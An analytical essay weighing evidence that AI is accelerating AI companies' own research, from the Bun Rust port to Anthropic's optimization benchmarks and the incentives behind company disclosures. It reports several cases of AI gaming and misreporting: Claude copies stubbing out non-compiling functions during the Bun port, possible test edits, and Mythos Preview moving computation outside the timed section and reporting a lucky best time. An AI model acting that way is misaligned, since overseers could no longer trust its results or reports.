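*How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes how four OpenAI engineers built the Android version of Sora, an app that made videos from written prompts, between October 8 and November 5, 2025. They used about 5 billion tokens and estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the app. The result was a real product, and Android users made more than a million videos with it in the first 24 hours.

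Sora already had an iPhone app, so Codex could read how a feature worked there and reproduce its logic for Android. The engineers designed the app's structure, wrote the login and basic networking code, and built a few complete features for Codex to imitate. They also tested the app themselves, because Codex couldn't see it run.

At one point the engineers asked Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone code in one go. The result technically worked, but the user experience was poor and the code was unreliable, so they dropped it. Codex had the same iPhone code to copy in both cases, which suggests that the engineers' planning and examples made much of the difference. Even with that help, they couldn't speed up the project just by running more Codex sessions, because each one produced more work to review.

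The speed-up is hard to calculate because Hum and Marsan say only that such an app would typically take many engineers several months. Four people working for 28 days is about 3.7 person-months. The team was 6.5 times as productive if the app would otherwise have taken six engineers four months, but 3.2 times as productive if four engineers could have adapted the iPhone app in three months. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch, so there is no long record of how easy the code was to maintain.

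Anthropic's Cowork, released as a research preview in January 2026, lets people who don't program give Claude tasks involving the files on their computer. Staff said that the team built it in about a week and a half and that Claude Code wrote all of the code. Both statements are easier to believe because Cowork uses the same underlying agent as Claude Code, so the team was mostly building a new app around an agent that already worked. The week and a half is therefore not a measure of how long it takes to build such a product from scratch.

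### The port of Bun

Much more is public about Bun. Sumner created it, and has worked for Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code and many memory errors, which can crash a program or make it use more and more memory. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that rejects many such errors before a program can run. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

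Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he set up loops in which one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. The first complete draft didn't compile, and at one stage it had about 16,000 errors to fix. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed Bun's full set of tests on every platform, and he merged it.

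Copies of Claude interfered with each other's files within minutes, and later some replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them. The tests filled the computer's disk and crashed it several times. Sumner mostly responded by changing the instructions rather than correcting the code himself. He could supervise the work alone, but he spent much of the eleven days reading the output and looking for such problems.

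Sumner says the AI cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that the real cost to Anthropic was lower, since the company makes a profit at those prices. The $165,000 covers only the work before the merge.

By hand, Sumner thinks, the port would have taken three engineers about a year. How much faster AI made it depends on when the job was finished:

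| Possible end of the job | Days from the start | A year divided by this time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass and the code is merged, May 14 | 11 | 33 |
| Claude Code starts using it, June 17 | 45 | 8 |
| Stable public release, August 20 | 109 | 3.3 |

The last row is too harsh, because Bun's August release (Bun, 2026) contained many new features besides the port, and a port by hand would also have needed some time between passing the tests and release. The first row is too generous, because a company building a model needs code it can rely on. None of the rows measures time Anthropic saved, because according to Sumner the team would never have done the port by hand and would have kept fixing the errors one by one.

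The quality of the rewritten code is in dispute. Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old version. He calls the new code unreviewed, which is too strong, because two copies of Claude checked each line and Sumner read a lot of it, though he doesn't claim to have read it all.

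Kelley is right that passing the tests wasn't enough. By July 8, the team had fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but the total includes only faults noticed by then, more than a month before the stable release. A follow-up release in September fixed 202 issues, but it is unknown how many came from the port (Bun, 2026).

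Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted none of the tests, but this does not rule out editing them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. There could be good reasons for such changes. For example, one test expected Bun to give up with an error on a very deeply nested file, but the Rust version read the file because it needs less memory for such files.

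In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, doubts that the port achieved its purpose, because the Rust code contains so many sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual memory guarantees don't fully apply. Sumner says these sections make up about 4% of the code and expects the share to fall. He also reports that a test that used 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old version uses 0.6 gigabytes in the new one.

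The best evidence of quality comes from a customer, the software company Prisma, which had run into memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version. Prisma tried the Rust version on the same problems, found that it handled them, and used it for a new product. These were Prisma's own tests, so neither Claude nor Sumner could have adjusted the code to pass them.

The port is strong evidence that one expert with many copies of a model can carry out a huge engineering job, as long as the job is very precisely specified. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and Claude could use more than a million automatic checks to find its mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer similarly argues that other teams would need an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.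 AI companies have plenty of code like this, but they also have research questions for which no such tests exist, and the port provides little evidence about those.

### Models that helped to make models

The most relevant product claims are those in which AI contributed to a model, because a chat app or a JavaScript tool isn't a frontier model. These claims are harder to check because the code and training runs are private. It helps to look at which steps the AI did.

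OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the company, early versions helped staff debug the training run, manage the model's deployment, and interpret test results. In Epoch AI's list of phases, this work is mostly running and analyzing, with some building. It doesn't include deciding what kind of model to train. The phrase "creating itself" is also imprecise, because earlier versions helped with the training and the finished model can't have.

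The claim establishes that staff trusted the model with important work. It barely helps with estimating how much the model sped up progress, because "instrumental" could describe a tool that saved a few days or one that halved the time needed.

Anthropic gives a more specific example of this kind of work, in which a routine software upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times faster if a day means eight working hours. Such a repair can be worth more than the engineer's time it saves, because it also gets other people's experiments running again. But the gain would be much smaller if staff could have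 reversed the upgrade while they looked for the cause, as they might have done.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each change, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. People chose the piece of code and defined what counted as better, and AI searched for improvements.

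The two percentages imply that this component took up about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving turns a 100-day training run into a 99-day one, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but is far from doubling progress. AlphaEvolve is now dated, and current models could probably find more savings. The claim about it is still a good template for others of this kind because it gives both the improvement in one component and the effect on the whole.

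### Making training code faster

Controlled demonstrations avoid some of these problems because the company sets the task in advance and can give it to several models and to people.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it, and repeats. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The figures for the newer models in the table come from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview.

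| Model | Average speed-up | Running time left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 3 times | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times | 3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times | 2% |

Because the task stayed the same, the improvement within a year is good evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that uses only 1% of a chip's capacity can become up to 100 times as fast. Companies have already put a great deal of effort into their real training code, including the code behind AlphaEvolve's 1% gain, so it probably has far less room to improve.

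Claude's result of 52, against 4 for a skilled person working part of a day, supports Anthropic's narrow claim that Claude now outperforms people at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. It does not show that Claude is thirteen times as good as a person, because someone given a month would presumably get further than 4.

Models can also cheat on a task like this. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed section, which then only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded runs in which it detected cheating, and people checked the highest scores by hand. The reported average depends on these checks because runs with cheating would inflate it.

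Reporting a lucky result is a milder form of the same problem. On a different optimization job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a faster measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best time, although the typical time was about 7.58. The difference was only 1.4%, but it shows why averages are better evidence than best results and why the number of attempts matters.

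The software around the model also affects results. On another of Anthropic's tasks, speeding up low-level chip code, Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190 times with the standard setup and 427 times with an experimental one. So an improvement from one model to another might come partly from a better setup, unless the company used the same setup for both.

### The weak-supervision study

The second demonstration gave Claude more freedom. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The answer could matter if people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

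Researchers measure success by the share of a performance gap that a method closes. The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own score to the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that got the strong model to 64.6 would close 23% of the gap, and one that got it to 79.4 would close 97%. These scores are illustrative, but in the study two human researchers did close 23% of the gap and the agents closed 97%.

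The two researchers worked for about a week. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, proposing ideas, testing them and sharing what they found. That is roughly ten times as many hours as two people work in a normal week. The computing power cost about $18,000, or about $22 an hour, which would have been a cheap way to buy research if the agents' methods had been equally useful elsewhere.

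However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, possibly because hundreds of hours of trial and error against one score tend to produce methods that suit that score and set of models. Human researchers overfit too, but they have less time for it. The gap between 97% and 23% is therefore better evidence of how well agents can improve a given score than of how quickly they make discoveries a company can use.

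People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, and within them the agents designed every experiment themselves. This goes further than the training-code task, where Claude only had to speed up existing code. But few research problems have a clear numerical score, and finding one that does is often much of the work.

Outside partners ran a similar test with an unpublished machine-learning problem, so Claude couldn't have seen the solution in its training data. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The partners estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the four. They also saw poor judgment about which ideas were good, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. As in Anthropic's own study, it was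 easy to check whether an idea had worked.

Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgment directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. The researchers' choices were unusually easy to beat because the moments were ones where they had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were like the first group and the rest like the second, Claude would make the better choice about 24% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that Claude's judgment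 is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

### Frequent releases

A company that releases models more and more often might be using AI to develop them faster. Anthropic, for example, announced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within about five months. But the number of releases depends on how a company divides up its progress. If its best model improves by 12 points a year on some index, it can make that same progress with one release or with four that each add 3 points.

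Companies have reasons to release models in smaller steps, such as responding to a competitor or giving customers improvements sooner. More chips or a second team working in parallel would also allow more frequent releases without any help from AI. How much models improve per month is therefore more informative than how many are released.

Bun shows that stable releases can slow down even as AI produces more code than ever. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in one month from an automated account called "robobun", compared with 790 from Sumner. In the same period, Bun had its longest gap between stable releases since 2022 and repeatedly missed dates that Sumner had announced. People still had to decide when a very large change was ready.

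### Models held back from sale

Anthropic says it is withholding Mythos Preview because the model is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It offered the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws in it first. Some readers suspect that when a company keeps a model to itself, the model has become too valuable for research to share, but Anthropic's stated reason is different.

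This explanation has good support. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of the programme, which the partners could see for themselves. The company also says that its safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model, and it concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. The decision to withhold it is therefore strong evidence of ability in cybersecurity but weak evidence of automated research. Both abilities depend on skilled programming, but a model can be dangerous in cybersecurity long before it can replace researchers.

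Other companies may limit access to a model for other reasons. The model can be too expensive to run for many customers, or the company may not have enough chips. Exclusivity can attract publicity, and using the model internally first can give the company a head start over competitors. Sometimes the company doesn't make the choice. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Fable was unavailable for a while because the US government had imposed export controls.

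Withheld models matter when judging claims about automated research, because staff may be using a stronger model than anyone outside can test. Sumner ported Bun in May with a version of Fable that wasn't yet public, so at the time other engineers could inspect his code but couldn't try to repeat the port with the same model. Hum and Marsan built the Sora app with an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex, which any developer could use by the time they published their account in December 2025. When a company uses an unreleased model, outsiders can't find out how much of the success depended on the team until they get access to that model.

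## What companies gain and risk by what they say

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public, and the filing contains its highest figures yet for AI's share of the work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. For the previous quarter, Anthropic had reported a multiple of about 8, so either output rose more than fivefold in three months or the company changed what it counts. Anthropic doesn't define "contribution" in the filing, and it warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

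How far such figures should move a reader depends partly on what the company gains by publishing them.

### Reasons to claim more

The most direct gain is sales. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a statement that Claude Code does nearly all of Anthropic's own engineering is also an advertisement. The same goes for OpenAI and Codex.

Companies' statements also reach investors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic proposed a price range that would raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders. Business partners would invest another $26 billion in a private sale. At the top of the range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion. If a stronger claim about automated research raised that value by 1%, shareholders would gain about $10 billion.

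In its S-1 filing, Anthropic presents automated AI research to investors as a reason to buy its shares. It calls using each Claude model to build the next one "closing the loop" and counts this among the largest structural advantages in frontier AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this automation as the core of the business plan, because the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

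Claims of fast progress can also help a company recruit, since many researchers want to work where the best tools are. They give the company a role in making policy too, because a government that expects AI to start building itself will want advice from the few firms that can see it happening. Anthropic said in June that it planned to convene policymakers on the subject.

### Reasons to claim less

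Anthropic's safety policy requires it to strengthen its safeguards once AI dramatically accelerates progress. Stronger safeguards cost money and could delay a release. A company that announces it has reached this point also risks intervention by regulators.

Public alarm can also cost companies money. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share offering this year as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety.

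Secrecy from rivals is another reason for restraint, and the one Anthropic gave for withholding the details behind its judgment on Claude Mythos Preview.

### One company, two descriptions

These incentives don't simply cancel out, because a company can address different audiences in different documents. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it wrote in the launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the model had helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" during testing. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the same model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

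Both statements can be true, because a model can make a few projects possible without doubling the overall pace of research. But the launch post presents successes selected for customers, while the system card reports a judgment that would have had serious consequences if the company had reached the opposite conclusion.

| Document | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote about AI's contribution | Effect of a stronger claim |
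|---|---|---|---|
| System card, Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | "Well below" human researchers | Costlier safeguards |
| Share filing | October 26 | Over 90% of code contributions | Higher share price, lawsuits if false |
| Amended share filing | November 2 | Future models may soon bring dramatic acceleration | More alarm, but better legal protection |
| Launch post, Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Made infeasible projects feasible | More sales |
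| System card, Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Threshold not crossed | Costlier safeguards |

The November system card is the most disputed of these. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR had estimated only days earlier that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* describes METR's finding as a rough doubling with many uncertainties. METR's estimate was for a different, internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. An estimate of 1.9 is just under the factor of 2 in Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't prove the company wrong. But if the figure could be as high as 3, there is a substantial chance that it is above 2, which makes a confident "no" hard to justify.

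Anthropic disclosed more in its amended share filing. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company added that it might soon reach the dramatic acceleration described in its safety policy, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models. It also admitted that it had previously failed to promptly notice a large increase in the pace of its research. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the same account. The admission makes Anthropic's earlier reassurances less reliable even if they were sincere, because the company may not have known how fast its research was progressing.

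### The timing of the June essay

In early May 2026, Anthropic told Axios that it saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development. Later that month, it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. On June 1, it confidentially submitted a draft of its share filing (Anthropic, 2026). On June 4, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered *When AI builds itself*, the essay with the 80% figure.

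Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the essay's timing made some observers wonder whether it was meant to create hype before the offering.

A three-day gap is weak evidence of a publicity campaign. If Anthropic publishes something notable about automated research once a month, on a random day, the chance that one publication falls within three days before or after any given date is about 23%, since that window covers seven days out of thirty. If a company planning a campaign would have a 60% chance of publishing in the same window, the timing has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favour of a campaign, which would raise a suspicion of 20% to about 40%.

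Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful in June. US rules restrict publicity that could raise demand for shares before investors have a full prospectus, and the regulator can delay an offering over such publicity. Anthropic's June 1 announcement was bare because the rule it cited allows a company to give little more than the basic facts. Publishing an essay about AI that builds itself in the same week carried some legal risk, which makes a deliberate campaign a little less likely.

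The essay reached investors when it could help the company most. A reader can therefore treat its figures as statements in the company's interest, whether or not anyone planned the timing.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but it becomes vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests differ more.

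Suppose AI does some share of a company's research, and readers think every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The company knows the true share and always wants readers to believe a number 10 points higher. It can't credibly state an exact number. If readers believed the stated number, the company would add 10 points, and if they subtracted 10 points to correct for this, it would add 20.

Two vague statements can still be credible. Suppose a company calls its automation "modest" if the true share is below 30% and "large" if it is above. Readers will guess the middle of each range, which is 15% for "modest" and 65% for "large". A company at exactly 30% wants readers to believe 40%, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no preference. Companies below 30% do better with "modest" and those above do better with "large", so none has a reason to lie.

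If the company wanted readers' estimates to be 25 points too high, even this would fail, and readers should ignore whatever it says. The model fits phrases such as OpenAI's "strong progress" toward an automated researcher better than it fits figures for the share of code written by AI, which a company has to count and could get into trouble for inventing.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make cheap talk more informative. Suppose the company wants investors to believe an automation figure 20 points too high and regulators to believe one 10 points too low, and cares equally about both. If it can make only one public statement, the best compromise is for both to believe a figure 5 points too high. This smaller bias lets it credibly distinguish three levels of automation, instead of two if it were talking only to investors.

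Companies avoid some of this discipline by putting their successes in launch posts and their doubts in system cards, but readers can restore it by reading the two together.

### When a signal costs something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action that takes money or effort can convince people when words do not. For example, education can show an employer that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier to get.

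Suppose an AI company would gain $1 billion by convincing investors that it is highly automated. It could invite outside evaluators to look through its records. If its claims are true, this costs $50 million in staff time. If they are exaggerated, the evaluators will find out, and the company will lose $2 billion. Only an honest company gains by inviting evaluators, so the invitation is strong evidence that its claims are true.

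An action is evidence for a company's claim only if taking it would hurt the company more when the claim is false. Spending $50 million on advertising would prove nothing, because it costs the same whether the claim is true or false.

An action can also support one claim better than another. Anthropic's amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Few companies would commit so much unless they expected AI to be very valuable. But Anthropic would need that computing capacity to serve customers even if AI contributed little to its research, so the commitments are weak evidence of automated research.

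### When silence counts against a company

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a company will disclose good news it can prove, so readers should assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

Suppose that investors reward companies where AI leads more of the research, and that the share at five companies is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If all five stay silent, investors assume each is at the average, 30%, so the company at 50% gains by publishing. The average of the remaining four is then 25%, so the company at 40% publishes too, followed by the companies at 30% and 20%. Only the company at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors can infer its share from its silence.

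Real companies stay silent about automated research all the time, because the argument depends on conditions that mostly don't hold here:

- Readers have to know that the company has the number. Suppose half of all companies have never measured their automation. Investors can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding a low score, so they estimate about 26% for any silent company, and those at 10% and 20% can safely say nothing.
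- Disclosure has to be free. A company whose score would help its rivals may keep even excellent news to itself.
- The company must be unable to fake the number. Outsiders can't yet verify an automation score, and companies can choose their own definitions.
- Readers have to know which direction is good news. A high score pleases investors and worries regulators, so silence could mean that the score is too low for one audience or too high for the other.

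The last condition is the most damaging. A reader who concludes from other companies' silence that those companies must be far behind Anthropic is assuming that they would have wanted to publicize a high score.

### Statements against interest

A claim is stronger evidence when it hurts the company that makes it, because a company has little reason to say something false that hurts its own interests. The likelihood ratio measures how much stronger the evidence is.

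A reader might initially think there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research. If claiming this helps to sell shares, the company might do so with a probability of 80% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The company is then twice as likely to make the claim if it is true, so the reader's probability rises to 33% on hearing it. If the claim would instead force the company to adopt costly safeguards, the company might make it with a probability of 30% if it is true and only 2% if it is false. It is then 15 times as likely to make the claim if it is true, and the reader's probability rises to 79%.

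The reader has to know which of these situations applies. Suppose she is 80% sure that making the claim was against the company's interests but thinks there is a 20% chance that the company was really trying to impress investors. The probability that the company would make the claim is then 40% if the claim is true (80% of 30% plus 20% of 80%) and 9.6% if it is false. This modest doubt about the motive removes most of the claim's extra weight, lowering the ratio from 15 to about 4 and her final probability from 79% to 51%.

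Before crediting a company with candour, it makes sense to ask what decision was pending when it spoke and who would make it. A company publishes a system card when it wants to release a model, so it benefits from finding the model safe enough and not from admitting that it can't rule out a danger. In a launch post, the weaknesses the company admits deserve more attention than the successes it reports.

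Companies have good legal reasons to warn about everything in a share filing, so a general warning there about recursive self-improvement is weak evidence that it is close. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, as noting that long lists are common. Anthropic's admission that it had already missed a large speed-up deserves more weight because it is specific, concerns the past, and is embarrassing for a company that promises to monitor such speed-ups.

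### Are calls for a slowdown marketing?

In the June essay, Anthropic argued for the ability to pause frontier AI development. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Days earlier, OpenAI had published its account of how AI was accelerating its research, and on the same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes both posts.

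Critics see these calls as self-serving, either as hype, since a product that might be too powerful sounds like a good investment, or as an attempt to hold back competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile, reports that some in the industry already saw Amodei as someone who wanted to slow AI down and shut out the competition.

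Supporters reply that no sensible company frightens its customers and regulators for publicity. The State of AI, a news site, makes this case about an Anthropic safety researcher who publicly voiced alarm about future AI. It argues that companies spend money to suppress such headlines, and that no bank selling the company's shares would want them just before meeting investors.

The supporters are right that raising alarm hurts a company, but Anthropic risked little by calling for a pause. It supported one only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, and Nolan thought they were unlikely to agree. If Anthropic put the chance of agreement at 1%, its expected loss from the call was a hundredth of what a pause would cost. In February, it had dropped its own commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in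 advance. Its share filing, as thezvi reads it, leaves most of the slowdown to the industry as a whole. The exception is a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is the kind of action that carries more weight under Spence's argument.

The filing also offers a test of the hype theory. If talk of danger sold shares, the company would have emphasized it to investors. Instead, thezvi finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tries to sound like a normal company. The filing does emphasize closing the loop. This suggests that the claim of fast progress attracts investors, while the danger is mentioned because the company has to disclose it. The June essay contained both, which is a reason to discount its productivity figures more heavily than its warnings.

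Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether a company gains from such statements. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. The price range in November implied about $1 trillion, even though Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon see dramatic acceleration. If that warning was meant as hype, it didn't work very well. But it may have had no effect either way, because AI shares were falling generally and the October drop came after the company had disclosed financial details.

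The theory about holding back competitors is hard to test because it can explain a call for a slowdown whether a company is ahead or behind. In June, when Anthropic had just become the most valuable AI company, a pause would have protected its lead. By September it was struggling against OpenAI, according to thezvi, and a slowdown would have given it time to catch up. Since the motive fits both situations, it doesn't help distinguish a sincere call from a cynical one. A company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence.

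OpenAI had a different interest in September, when it was useful to sound responsible. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and it had just begun to release a model it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Asking for mandatory rules might also have helped it to shape them. Pachocki argued that the need to build defences is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, a position Kahn finds somewhat contradictory.

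Company leaders can be sincere and still be wrong. In 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61 billion, Amodei was already calling himself one of the most bullish people on AI progress, so he probably didn't invent the view for the share offering. But people who believe that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to found and join these companies, so the belief would be common there even if it were false. Their calls for a slowdown are decent evidence of what they expect, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI is speeding up research now.

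### What the law punishes

Legal penalties can make a company's statements stronger evidence, because the company then risks more by making a false statement than a true one. How much more it risks depends on where it makes the statement.

Companies take the greatest risk with what they say in share filings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic sold $64.4 billion of shares and a false statement caused a 10% fall, investors could claim about $6.4 billion. Investors suing over blog posts or interviews have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud, which also applies to private companies and requires proof of intent or recklessness.

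The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over "AI washing", or false claims about the use of AI. In the first, in March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had claimed its drive-through system eliminated human order-taking, when people had to help with the vast majority of orders. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he told investors AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases, when the automation rate was effectively zero.

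These claims were outright false. A company that reports 90% under a generous definition is much safer legally, although it can still be liable if the definition makes the number misleading. So the law gives readers good reason to believe that Anthropic didn't make up its 90%, but little reason to believe that the figure means what they would assume.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising without proving intent, and it expects companies to have evidence for what they advertise. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though tests found it was 53% accurate on general text. A company that promised customers a fourfold speed-up based on a staff survey could face the same demand for evidence.

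California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law probably applies to a company's finding that a model hasn't crossed a safety threshold, but probably not to a claim about how much of its code AI writes, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

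The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It would be hard to punish Anthropic for its judgment on Mythos 5.2 even if METR's estimate proved more accurate, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a speed-up is above or below 2.

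### What escapes

Courts dismiss lawsuits over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In its filing, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialization did. Nobody could prove that prediction false in court, and an investor who lost money would struggle to show that they had relied on it.

The law partly protects opinions. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a share filing isn't false just because it proves wrong. It can still be unlawful if the company didn't hold it, or misled readers by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. Anthropic's statement that it may soon see dramatic acceleration wouldn't be a problem just because the acceleration didn't happen, but it would be if the company's own measurements pointed the other way.

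Forecasts by listed companies have further protection if the company includes proper warnings. Congress excluded initial share offerings from this protection, but courts may still reject a claim about a forecast if specific warnings surround it, which is one reason for the 93 pages. A federal appeals court also held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, that describing a risk as only possible can be misleading if it has already happened. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has a reason to admit past failures it might have preferred to leave out.

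Saying nothing is mostly safe for a company. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the general rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company can therefore publish no automation figures without breaking that rule, but publishing only its best figure may be a half-truth.

A quick way to judge how much a company risks by an announcement is to imagine what evidence would prove it false. The company's own records could disprove "Claude wrote more than 90% of our code contributions in September", once a court had settled what counts as a contribution. It is hard to think of evidence that would disprove "strong progress toward an automated AI researcher", so OpenAI risked very little by writing it.

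## How earlier statements held up

The likelihood ratio depends partly on how often a company makes statements that turn out to be false. Motives are only indirect evidence of this, but enough time has passed for readers to check several earlier statements.

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the speaker's exact words, because forecasts tend to get bolder as people repeat them. The deadline should come from those words, and the measure should ideally be the one a listener would have assumed at the time, not whichever makes the speaker look best or worst. It also helps to know what the judge expected to find, because the people with the data usually work for the company, and outsiders who check have often already taken a side.

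### Amodei's forecast about code

Speaking about jobs in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

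Within days, Fortune (2025) reported a stronger version of the forecast, 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed the "may" to "will".

The forecast's deadline was September 2025, but its scope is less clear, because "the code" could mean Anthropic's code or everyone's. In an October 2025 assessment for Redwood Research, Greenblatt charitably took it to mean Anthropic's. He counted code that engineers merge, including extra code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, but excluded code that models produce during their own training. His estimate was about 50%, well short of the forecast 90%, although a minority of teams had reached that level.

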